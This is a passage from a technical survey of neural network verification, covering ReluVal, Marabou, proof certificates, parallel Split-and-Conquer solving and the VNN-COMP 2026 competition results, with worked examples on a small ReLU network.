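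Larger regions took much longer to verify. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by joining two copies of a network, much as PyFair later did for fairness. This approach, which doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, worked only on small networks.

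### ReluVal: bounds without a solver

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents ReluVal, an early alternative to Reluplex that uses neither simplex nor SMT solving. ReluVal propagates bounds from an input region through the network to bound its outputs. If these bounds prove the property, it stops. Otherwise, it tests a sample input from the region, and if that is not a counterexample, it halves one of the input ranges and repeats the process on each half.

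Plain interval limits are often too loose because they don't capture how different neurons depend on the same inputs. Suppose one neuron computes 2x and another −x, with x between 0 and 1. Adding their separate ranges, [0, 2] and [−1, 0], gives [−1, 2], although the sum is x, which stays within [0, 1]. ReluVal therefore stores each neuron's limits as formulas in the inputs, called symbolic intervals. When a neuron could be either on or off, ReluVal may have to replace a formula with a number, which loses information.

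For the small network on the first section's box, 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0, plain intervals give a lower limit of 0.1 for the sum entering N21. The symbolic version keeps the formula 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2 and gives the exact minimum, 0.3. On the box with x1 starting at 0.2, N12 is undecided, so ReluVal replaces its output with the range [0, 1] and gets the same inconclusive lower limit as before, −0.1. Dividing the range of x1 into [0.2, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6] and [0.6, 1] raises the lower limit to 0.02, 0.08 and 0.1 respectively, which proves the property without splitting on any neuron.

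ReluVal saves further work by using gradients. It halves the range of the input that most influences the output. If the output only rises or only falls with some input, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range. In this box, the sum entering N21 rises with x1 and falls with x2, so its minimum is at the corner (0.2, 0), where it is 0.06.

On the ACAS Xu properties, Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. The speedup varied widely by property. The time for φ6 fell from 61 hours to 47 seconds, while φ2 took about 33 hours instead of 34. ReluVal took about four hours to complete φ1 on all 45 networks, including those on which Reluplex had timed out, and under three hours to complete φ7. Some of the speedup may come from hardware, since ReluVal distributes the smaller boxes across several processor cores.

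ACAS Xu also suits this approach because each network has only five inputs to divide, whereas an image has hundreds. On an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by 1 unit of brightness, and 721 when it could change by 2. The share proved robust fell quickly towards zero as the limit rose to 5.

Wang and colleagues also found that Reluplex had wrongly reported violations of φ2 on two networks, so the correct number of violations is 33, not 35. Rounding caused the mistakes. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, and small errors build up over many operations. ReluVal rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which can make its limits looser but not wrong.

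The Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete if it uses exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and a large query can require millions of simplex steps. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. They acknowledged that these checks raised confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

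### Marabou

Marabou began as a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex by a group centred on Stanford and the Hebrew University. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that combines the two approaches. It searches over the states of the ReLUs, as Reluplex does, and at every stage of the search it also computes bounds layer by layer through the whole network. It offers seven methods for computing these bounds, including symbolic intervals like ReluVal's. The search uses the new bounds immediately, and they may show that more ReLUs are fixed as active or inactive.

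DeepSoI has replaced the original repair procedure as the default. It adds up the errors at all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero. In the search above, the first solution had f12 = 0.5 where ReLU(b12) was 0.2, an error of 0.3. Reluplex would repair N12 by itself and perhaps introduce errors at other neurons, whereas DeepSoI looks for a change that reduces the total. If the total reaches zero, the solution is a genuine counterexample. If a split is necessary, DeepSoI chooses the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total.

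Marabou 2.0 also splits cases by changing the limits on variables instead of adding equations, which cuts the running time of its simplex component by more than half. It can divide a query among several processors, and it accepts more than ten kinds of non-linear function, whereas the first version handled only ReLU and maximum. Outside aviation, Marabou has been applied to Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. It proved that, for most of the job profiles examined, users could not get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs, but it found exceptions for some. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) uses the older Reluplex algorithm as the basis of a framework for convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

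### Certificates for an UNSAT answer

A wrong SAT answer, like the two for φ2, is easy to expose by running the network on the supposed counterexample. A wrong UNSAT answer is more dangerous, because it means a faulty network has been declared safe and there is no counterexample to test. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, therefore extended Marabou to produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

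The proof is a tree that follows the case splits. At the end of each branch, only linear constraints matter, and Farkas' lemma guarantees a short proof that they conflict. This short proof is a list of multipliers, one for each equation. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives an equation that no values within the limits can satisfy.

The running example needs three equations, written so that each equals zero:

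1. x1 − x2 − f11 = 0
2. x1 + x2 − f12 = 0 (only when N12 is on)
3. 0.5·f11 − 0.2·f12 − b21 = 0

| Case | Multipliers | Combined equation | Largest possible left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| N12 on | −0.5, 0.2, −1 | b21 − 0.3·x1 + 0.7·x2 = 0 | −0.06 |
| N12 off | −0.5, 0, −1 | b21 + 0.2·f12 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 = 0 | −0.1 |

The last column uses the limits b21 ≤ 0, x1 ≥ 0.2 and x2 ≤ 0, together with f12 = 0 in the second case. In both cases, the left side must equal zero but these limits make it negative, so there is no solution. Marabou had to search for the multipliers, but a checker can verify each contradiction just by multiplying and adding. The checker also confirms that the two branches cover both states of N12, and that any bounds derived from ReLUs, such as those that fix N11 as on and N22 as off, follow from permitted rules.

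Isac and colleagues tested this on four properties of all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou answered UNSAT to 113 of the 180 queries, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million branch ends. The checker rejected 77 of these, spread over 16 queries. An exact SMT solver, cvc5, then confirmed that all 77 were UNSAT, taking under 20 seconds for each, so Marabou's answers were correct despite the flawed proofs. Recording the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time, measured with several bound-tightening methods turned off because they could not yet produce proofs. The initial simplification of each query also produced no proof. In Marabou 2.0, proof production still works with only some features and not with parallel solving.

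Proof size is another limit. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a proof grows with the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for ways to shrink such proofs, but short ones may not always exist. If every UNSAT query had a proof of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP, and whether it does is an open question in complexity theory.

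The first checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so it could in principle make the same kind of error as Marabou. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They also used Imandra to prove the central step correct, meaning that if the checker accepts a list of multipliers, the linear constraints conflict. Users no longer have to trust Marabou's large code base or the rounding in either program, but checking is slower. Desmartin and colleagues proved some facts about how the checker handles case splits and derived bounds, but left a proof of the complete program for later.

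Even a fully certified checker would confirm only that the constraints it receives have no solution. Someone still has to translate the network and the property into those constraints correctly. The constraints also use exact real numbers, whereas an aircraft's computer would use floating-point arithmetic. In the running example, the sum entering N21 never falls below 0.06 for any input in the box, so rounding errors are far too small to matter. If the margin were a billionth, the proof would still be valid for the exact network, but a computer using 32-bit numbers might output the other class.

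## Dividing a proof among many processors: Split-and-Conquer

The two halves of a case split are separate queries, so two processors can solve them at the same time. After enough splits, a hundred processors can share one proof. But nobody knows beforehand how hard each part will be, and one hard part can occupy a single processor for hours after the others have finished. To address this, Wu and colleagues added an algorithm called Split-and-Conquer to Marabou in 2020, which divides a part again whenever it takes too long.

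### Splitting again after a timeout

The algorithm keeps a queue of queries, each with a time budget:

1. Divide the original query into N₀ parts, give each a budget of T₀ seconds, and put them in the queue.
2. Whenever a processor is free, take the next part and run the solver on it.
3. If the answer is SAT, the original query is SAT and the search stops.
4. If the answer is UNSAT, that part needs no further work.
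5. If the budget runs out, divide the part into N smaller ones, multiply the budget by F, and put the new parts in the queue.
6. When no parts are left, the original query is UNSAT.

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues set N₀ to the number of processors, N to 4 and F to 1.5. The first budget, in seconds, was a tenth of the network's size, which would be 30 seconds for an ACAS Xu network with its 300 ReLUs.

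Split-and-Conquer is sound and complete if the underlying solver is sound and complete and the parts together cover the whole query. Any gap between the parts could contain a counterexample. The budgets must also grow, because with F equal to 1, a part that needed slightly more than its budget would time out, and its own parts might do the same, without end.

A call that times out is largely wasted work, but the share of such calls in a proof is limited. The search on an UNSAT query forms a tree, with the original query at the root and a line from each divided query to each of its N parts. A tree with t divided queries has N·t lines and therefore N·t + 1 nodes, so the divided queries make up t/(N·t + 1) of all nodes, which is less than 1/N. Starting with more than N parts lowers this share further. With N = 4, fewer than a quarter of the calls time out. The share of wasted time can be larger,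 because a call that times out runs for its full time limit while the others may finish almost at once.

### Input ranges or ReLUs

Wu and colleagues compared two ways of dividing a query. Input splitting halves the range of one input, as ReluVal does. ReLU splitting makes a case split on one neuron, as Reluplex does.

In the running example, class 1 wins everywhere in the box 0.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0, but the first bounds are too loose to prove it. If the verifier always halves the wider input range and uses only bound propagation on each piece, the proof takes four halvings and ends with five boxes. If it splits on ReLUs instead, the single split on N12 is enough, as in the Reluplex search.

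Input splitting suits the five inputs of ACAS Xu but fails on images, because halving the range of one pixel has almost no effect. If a neuron adds up n inputs with equal weights and equal ranges, halving one of those ranges narrows the range of the sum by a fraction 1/(2n). That is 10% with five inputs, but only 0.06% with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Halving every pixel's range once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. A ReLU split, by contrast, always fixes at least one neuron as active or inactive, however many inputs the network has.

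### Polarity

A good split produces parts of similar difficulty. Wu and colleagues compare a split whose parts take 10 and 300 seconds with one whose parts take 150 and 160. Both total 310 seconds, but two processors finish the first split in 300 seconds and the second in 160. Wu and colleagues also found that many splits don't help, because one or both parts take as long as the original query.

To estimate the balance cheaply, they use a quantity called polarity. If the sum entering an undecided ReLU lies between a (below zero) and b (above zero), then

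polarity = (a + b)/(b − a).

Polarity lies between −1 and 1 and is 0 when the limits are equally far from zero. If polarity is close to 1, the off case allows only a narrow range of sums, so bound propagation will probably settle that case quickly, but the on case stays almost as hard as the original query.

The example box leaves two ReLUs undecided:

| Neuron | a | b | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
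| N12 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2/1.8 ≈ 0.11 |
| N21 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82 |

The heuristic splits N12, the ReLU whose polarity is closest to zero, and this split completes the proof. Splitting N21 would not help, because class 1 wins whenever N21 is on, and the case with N21 off is the same as the original question. N21's polarity correctly indicates that this split is unbalanced but incorrectly indicates which side is easier, because polarity depends only on the neuron's limits and not on the property being proved.

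In a large network, Marabou considers only the first 5% of the undecided ReLUs, which is at most 15 in an ACAS Xu network. Fixing a neuron in an early layer can tighten the bounds of every later layer.

The sign of the polarity also determines which case Marabou tries first. If it is positive, the on case covers the wider range of sums and is more likely to contain a counterexample, so Marabou starts there. Marabou uses the same rule to repair a ReLU whose two variables are inconsistent. For example, if b can range from −2 to 1 and currently b = −1 and f = 1, the polarity is negative, so Marabou sets f to 0 instead of raising b to 1.

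### Iterative propagation

Some ReLUs have no balanced split. Wu and colleagues try to eliminate these before the main search, in a step called iterative propagation. For each undecided ReLU, Marabou temporarily assumes the state with the narrower range and runs the solver for two seconds. If the answer is UNSAT, no counterexample has the ReLU in that state, so Marabou fixes it in the other state. Fixing one ReLU may make it possible to fix others, so Marabou repeats the pass until it fixes nothing new.

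In the example, the narrower state of N12 is off. The solver returns UNSAT for that state, so Marabou fixes N12 as on. The sum entering N21 is then always above zero, which finishes the proof without a split.

The trials are independent, so many processors can run them at once. In a test on 120 queries with 32 cores, longer trials fixed more ReLUs, but lengthening them beyond 8 seconds per ReLU did not reduce the total time further.

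### The comparison on 680 queries

Wu and colleagues tested these techniques on three groups of queries. The first 180 were the ACAS Xu properties φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks. Another 200 checked whether slight changes to a camera image could shift a taxiing aircraft's estimated position by several metres. The last 300 were targeted-robustness queries on three MNIST networks, each checking whether small pixel changes could make the network give an image one particular wrong label. Each query had a one-hour time limit. Every configuration ran on eight cores except the sequential baseline, which ran on one.

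| Method | ACAS Xu (180) | Taxiing (200) | MNIST (300) | Total solved (680) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Marabou, one core | 141 | 175 | 151 | 467 |
| Input splitting only | 175 | 144 | 97 | 416 |
| ReLU splitting only | 170 | 181 | 203 | 554 |
| Full method | 176 | 184 | 214 | 574 |
| Neurify | 172 | 181 | 180 | 533 |

The full method splits inputs on ACAS Xu and ReLUs on the image networks. It also uses iterative propagation and the polarity rule, which determines which case to try first. Without these two additions, it solves 559 queries, so most of the improvement comes from how the queries are split.

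On the image networks, input splitting with eight cores solved fewer queries than Marabou did with one, so a verifier that splits badly can do worse with more processors. The gain from 467 to 574 is harder to interpret because the full method had eight times the computing power of the baseline. The comparison between input splitting and ReLU splitting is fairer because both had eight cores.

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes Neurify, the same group's successor to ReluVal. ReluVal may replace an undecided neuron's formula with plain numbers, whereas Neurify encloses the neuron's output between two sloping lines and so keeps its dependence on the inputs. In the running example, this raises the lower limit for the sum entering N21 from −0.1 to −0.011, just short of a proof. If the limits are inconclusive, Neurify splits the undecided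 neuron with the largest estimated influence on the output and gives both cases to a linear solver. On ACAS Xu it splits input ranges instead.

Neurify solved 172 ACAS Xu queries, compared with 176 for the full method. Its solved queries took 1.6 hours in total, while Marabou's took 17. Much of the time difference comes from φ1, which Neurify proved on all 45 networks in about nine minutes, while Marabou needed 11 hours to prove it on 43. This property is unusually easy for a method based on bounds. It requires the clear-of-conflict score to stay below 1,500, and Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that on one of the networks the score never reaches 1. Neurify found fewer violations of φ2 (33 against 39) because it has to find them by sampling.

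Marabou's overall lead of 41 queries came mostly from the smallest MNIST network, which has only 100 hidden neurons. Marabou solved 93 queries on that network and Neurify solved 62. On everything else the two were nearly level, at 481 and 471. They often solved different queries, so running both would have solved noticeably more than running either one.

Bak and colleagues obtained a better result on ACAS Xu with another parallel method. Their tool, nnenum, passes the whole input region through the network one neuron at a time and splits the region in two wherever a neuron could be either on or off, so it visits every activation pattern the region can produce. Running 12 threads on a laptop, it resolved each of the 180 φ1–φ4 queries in under ten minutes. It also found that the network checked for φ7 violates that property, whereas Reluplex had timed out on it.

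For φ9, nnenum explored 338,600 patterns in 88 seconds. An older program that explored the same patterns took three and a half hours, 143 times as long. Using twelve threads can explain at most a factor of 12, so the rest of the speedup must come from reducing the computation in each step. An earlier version of Marabou's parallel mode took more than four hours for this query.

### Up to 1,000 workers in the cloud

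To see how far parallel solving could scale, Wu and colleagues also ran Split-and-Conquer on Amazon's Lambda cloud service. Each worker tries to solve one part within its budget and returns either an answer or a list of smaller parts. They tested this with between 4 and 1,000 workers on five of the hardest UNSAT queries on ACAS Xu that four cores could solve in under two hours.

The running time fell steadily as workers were added, up to more than a hundred. The gains then levelled off, with the queries taking only a few minutes. The time budgets partly explain why. The first budget was 5 seconds and each later one was 1.5 times the previous one, so a part that appears only after four successive timeouts cannot start until about 41 seconds in, even if hundreds of workers are free. All five queries used input splitting on networks with five inputs. Wu and colleagues left for later work the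 question of whether ReLU splitting scales equally well.

Even perfect scaling would not remove the exponential growth in work. If each additional undecided ReLU doubles the work, doubling the processors makes up for one ReLU, and a thousand processors make up for about ten. Real searches usually grow more slowly because many neurons become fixed along the way, but the work can still grow beyond what the available processors can handle. In one of the Reluplex robustness tests, a tenfold increase in δ multiplied the proof time by roughly 2,400. As *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains, verifiers depend heavily on discarding impossible cases and limiting how many new ones they create.

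### Later ways of sharing the work

General SMT solvers can use parallel hardware for divide-and-conquer solving, where each processor gets part of the query, or for portfolio solving, where several solvers, or several configurations of one solver, attempt the same query. According to *Partitioning Strategies for Distributed SMT Solving* (2023), divide-and-conquer could dramatically outperform the best sequential solving, but only if the query is partitioned effectively. *Parallel SMT Solving via Dynamic Partitioning, Core-Guided Pruning, and Backbone Detection* (2026) combines partitioning with a search, similar to iterative propagation, for values that a variable must take in every solution.

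Marabou 2.0 supports both approaches. Wu and colleagues (2024) state that Split-and-Conquer now uses input splitting by default only for networks with ten inputs or fewer. In the new portfolio mode, every processor works on the complete query with a different random seed. This can help because Marabou's DeepSoI procedure makes random choices, and some seeds lead to an answer sooner than others.

The parts in Split-and-Conquer do not exchange information, so several processors may each find the same contradiction. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriStable, a tool that processes a batch of branches at a time and then combines the results. If a combination of on and off neurons proves impossible in one branch, the tool avoids that combination in all later ones.

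*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) combines the two kinds of split by cutting the input region along the boundary where a chosen neuron switches on. For N12 in the running example, that boundary is the diagonal line x1 + x2 = 0. On ACAS Xu, the tool needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.5% of cases, and in one case it needed 17,532 instead of 621,592. But each cut requires linear programming, and the tool was faster in only 11.6% of cases.

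Lookahead branching spends more time choosing each split. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, use a score similar to polarity only to shortlist ten ReLUs. Marabou then tries a split on each one, followed by a second split, and counts how many other neurons become fixed. If a trial fixes m neurons in one case and n in the other, its score is m·n/(m + n + 1). Fixing five in each case scores 2.3, while fixing nine in one case and one in the other scores 0.8. Bounds that hold in both cases of a trial hold for the whole query, so the trials can also fix neurons permanently.

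Lookahead's extra computation is worthwhile mainly on hard queries, so Marabou uses it only for the first five levels of splits. It increased the time for one easy query from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds but reduced the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds. On 235 queries about activation patterns, lookahead raised the number solved from 30 to 47 with one of Marabou's standard branching rules and from 19 to 24 with another. On the larger MNIST networks, it changed the number solved by at most six out of 500.

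## What verifiers can prove in 2026: the annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, compares verifiers more evenly than papers about individual tools. Those papers usually compare a new tool with a few older ones, on queries and hardware that its developers chose. In VNN-COMP, research groups propose benchmarks and submit tools, and the organisers run the tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results, which cover thirteen tools.

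Each test, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a timeout or "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, as many as fifteen correct answers earn. Speed earns no bonus. On each benchmark, a set of related instances, the best tool's total is set to 100 and the others are scaled proportionally.

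Each team picks one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors, while the other two have fewer processors and a GPU, a chip that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Ten of the thirteen tools used a GPU. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and an extended track had six more benchmarks with 245 instances.

### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

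The leading tools combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound, splitting a query into parts when the bounds are too loose to decide it. ReluVal and Neurify worked this way in 2018, but today's tools compute tighter bounds and process many parts in parallel.

Take neuron N12 in the running example, on the box 0.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0. The sum entering it, s = x1 + x2, lies between −0.8 and 1, so N12 is undecided. Two straight lines enclose its output:

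- N12 is at most (5/9)·(s + 0.8), a line that meets the ReLU at both ends of the range.
- N12 is at least α·s, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line is least accurate at s = 0, where it gives 0.44 although the ReLU's output is 0.

To bound a later value, the verifier works backwards and replaces each undecided neuron with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. The sum entering N21 is 0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12. Since N12 has a negative weight, a lower limit for this sum requires the upper line:

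0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.2·(5/9)·(x1 + x2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.389·x1 − 0.611·x2 − 0.089.

The minimum over the box is −0.011, at (0.2, 0). This is the limit that Neurify reached, just short of a proof.

α,β-CROWN, whose development team is based at the University of Illinois, won the competition in 2025 and 2026. Its name refers to two kinds of adjustable number. The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. Suppose the verifier needs a lower limit for N12 − 0.5·s, which equals half the size of s and so is never negative. A slope of 0 gives a limit of −0.5, and a slope of 1 gives −0.4. A slope of 0.5 gives 0, which is exact. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so the tool can improve all the slopes in a network together by gradient ascent, a close relative of the method that trains networks, and stop at any time.

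The β values use case splits to tighten the limits. If the tool assumes that N12 is off, the sum entering N21 becomes 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, with a minimum of 0.1 at (0.2, 0). But N12 is on at that point, so the point doesn't belong to this case. α,β-CROWN therefore adds β·s to the formula, with β at least 0. In the off case s is never positive, so adding β·s never raises the value, and the minimum is still a valid lower limit. With β = 0.5 the formula becomes x1, whose minimum of 0.2 is the true minimum for this case. A limit of 0.1 would have been enough here, but in a long search, tighter limits finish branches earlier and avoid further splits.

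These calculations mostly multiply and add large arrays, which suits a GPU. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values, and gives some smaller networks to an exact optimiser. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that a technique added in 2025 more than halved the running time on one type of stability proof by discarding parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a violation.

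### Results on the aviation benchmarks

The table shows the six highest-ranked tools and nnenum, the path-enumeration tool from the previous section. A dash means the tool has no listed result.

| Place | Tool | Main-track score (maximum 2,400) | ACAS Xu solved (of 186) | Collins maintenance solved (of 62) | Other Collins benchmark solved (of 6) | Wrong answers in main track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
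| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 186 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 186 | 62 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 186 | 62 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 183 | 62 | – | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 177 | 62 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 184 | 45 | – | 1 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 183 | 62 | – | 58 |

The wrong answers include claimed violations for which the tool gave no valid counterexample.

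α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the main-track instances. Almost a third of these come from one benchmark of small text classifiers, which it solved completely, and without that benchmark the figure is 91%. Many other instances are easy too. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for a counterexample and then propagates bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 main-track benchmarks, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. NeuralSAT's entries list the same code version in both years, so its fall from second to fourth place partly reflects stronger competition. The two years' total scores are not comparable because the benchmarks changed. Marabou does not appear in either year's results, although its team supplied one of the benchmarks and one of its developers, Haoze Wu, helped organise both rounds. The competition therefore does not show how Marabou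 2.0 compares with the current leaders.

The ACAS Xu benchmark uses the ten properties from 2017. It checks φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Three tools solved every instance, proving that the property holds in 139 and finding a violation in 47. Of the violations, 39 are of φ2. Three networks violate φ3 and three violate φ4, but Katz and colleagues had applied those two properties to only 42 of the networks.

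PyRAT proved φ1 in less than 3 seconds on each of the 45 networks, whereas Reluplex took 110 hours for 41 of them. Vibecheck took 8.4 seconds to prove φ6, which took Reluplex 50 hours. Reluplex timed out on φ7, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds. Newer hardware accounts for part of the improvement, and ReluVal had already achieved much of the improvement in 2018.

The Collins maintenance benchmark consists of three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component. Seven tools solved all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding violations in 17. The other Collins Aerospace benchmark, in the extended track, has a much larger network, with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. Four tools found a counterexample for each of its six instances. Since none of the six properties held, the benchmark does not show whether a verifier could prove anything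 about a network with so many inputs.

### Comparing two networks or two inputs

Two new benchmarks use ACAS Xu networks in queries that the competition's older file format, VNN-LIB 1.0, could not express because it had no way to refer to several networks or to apply one network to several inputs. Daggitt (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, adds that the older format had no precise syntax or semantics. Version 2.0 fixes these problems. The organisers had not received descriptions of the benchmarks when they published the results, but the names and the format indicate what the benchmarks test.

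A monotonicity query applies one network to two inputs and checks whether raising an input value can move the output in the wrong direction. In the small example network, one might claim that y1 never falls when x1 rises. The inputs (0, 2) and (1, 2) are a counterexample, because y1 falls from −0.2 to −0.3. For ACAS Xu, one might sensibly claim that moving the intruder further away never worsens the score for "clear of conflict". All 50 monotonicity instances had violations, and four tools found every one. As with φ2, the property may be at fault rather than the networks.

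The other benchmark is called "isomorphic", a term for networks with the same structure but possibly different weights. A typical query checks whether two such networks, given the same input, can produce outputs that differ by more than a set amount. This check could show whether a retrained or compressed network still behaves like the original. Analyzing two networks together doubles the number of ReLUs, from 300 to 600 for a pair of ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, proving 46 and finding violations in 4. PyRAT solved 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32, although all four tools had solved at least 98.9% of the original ACAS Xu instances.

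### A verifier written by an AI coding agent

Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI model writes it, often with little line-by-line review. Vibecheck finished nine places above nnenum, which Wehbe and Bak also develop, and the organisers marked none of its answers wrong.

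That record is good evidence about the verifiers' answers on these benchmarks, but not about their code. For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A false proof may therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a violation.

ACT, a tool that ranked tenth, reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark based on Vision Transformers (Transformers that classify images). No other tool proved more than 123. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposers had removed the instances for which they found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT received full marks on it, although it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may be correct, but the competition had no way to check them.

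Code written by people has the same weakness, as the wrong answers from NeuralSAT, nnenum and Reluplex show. But AI allows a complicated verifier to appear more quickly, perhaps before anyone has studied its code in detail. An independent proof checker, like the one Desmartin and colleagues built for Marabou, reduces the need to trust the verifier's code. For a tool based on bound propagation, a certificate could list the splits and the α and β values, and a small program could recompute the bounds from them. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a long-term goal of the competition.

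### Rounding errors and planted counterexamples

Most verifiers use methods that assume exact real numbers, but they calculate with rounded ones. Rounding can push a computed lower limit slightly above the true minimum, and the verifier may then report a proof that exact arithmetic would not support. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for these errors when it runs on a CPU. In 2026 they entered it on a GPU machine, so the guarantee may not cover all of its results.

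Rounding also affects counterexamples. In 2025, the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, they accepted more counterexamples, and these contradicted more claims that a property held. CORA's wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 and NNV's from 0 to 19. Wrong answers from SobolBox, which infers from samples that a property holds and is not claimed to be sound, rose from 55 to 437.

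A tolerance can make a true property look false. In the running box, y1 is never below 0.06, and it equals 0.06 at (0.2, 0), so a tool that proves y1 ≥ 0.06 is correct. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, any value below 0.0601 counts as a violation, so (0.2, 0) counts as a counterexample.

The 2026 rule prevents this. The counterexample's input must meet the original limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and overrules any tool that claimed a proof. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns the points, but other tools lose none. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the checking software also rounds its results, so rounding can still decide cases very close to the boundary.

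SAT ReLU is one of two benchmarks that test soundness directly. It turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks, much like the NP-hardness proof for Reluplex. The correct answers are known, and half of the formulas have a solution. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 100, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers.

SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks, so an unsound tool might miss one and report a proof. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the benchmark, and their tool gave its only wrong answer in the main track on it. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the benchmark. Vibecheck gave none but left seven of the 60 instances unsolved.

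In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed queries whose correct answers are known from mathematical analysis. They found several problems with numerical tolerances and a programming bug in widely used verifiers.

### Which networks and regions are within reach

The number of parameters (weights and biases) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify:

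| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What varies | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | The drone's state, over ring-shaped regions | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Position, heading and speed | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision Transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 of the brightness range | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
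| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Pixels of one image | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to all pixels of one image | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

PyRAT proved 15 properties of the network with 138 million parameters and none of the network with 275 million. These percentages also depend on how the proposers chose the instances. For the Vision Transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers, they removed cases that simple bound propagation could prove, so the tools would solve a larger share of unfiltered images.

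The number of undecided ReLUs matters more than the number of parameters. A small change to one image may leave most neurons of a huge network fixed on or off, while a wide region can leave most neurons of a tiny network undecided. Li and Nguyen, who proposed a benchmark called Relusplitter, made networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. In the running box, the sum z entering N11 lies between 0.2 and 2, so the neuron is always on. Replacing it with

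1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z)

gives the same value for every z but introduces two undecided ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 Relusplitter instances, which include both original and altered networks. PyRAT solved 94.

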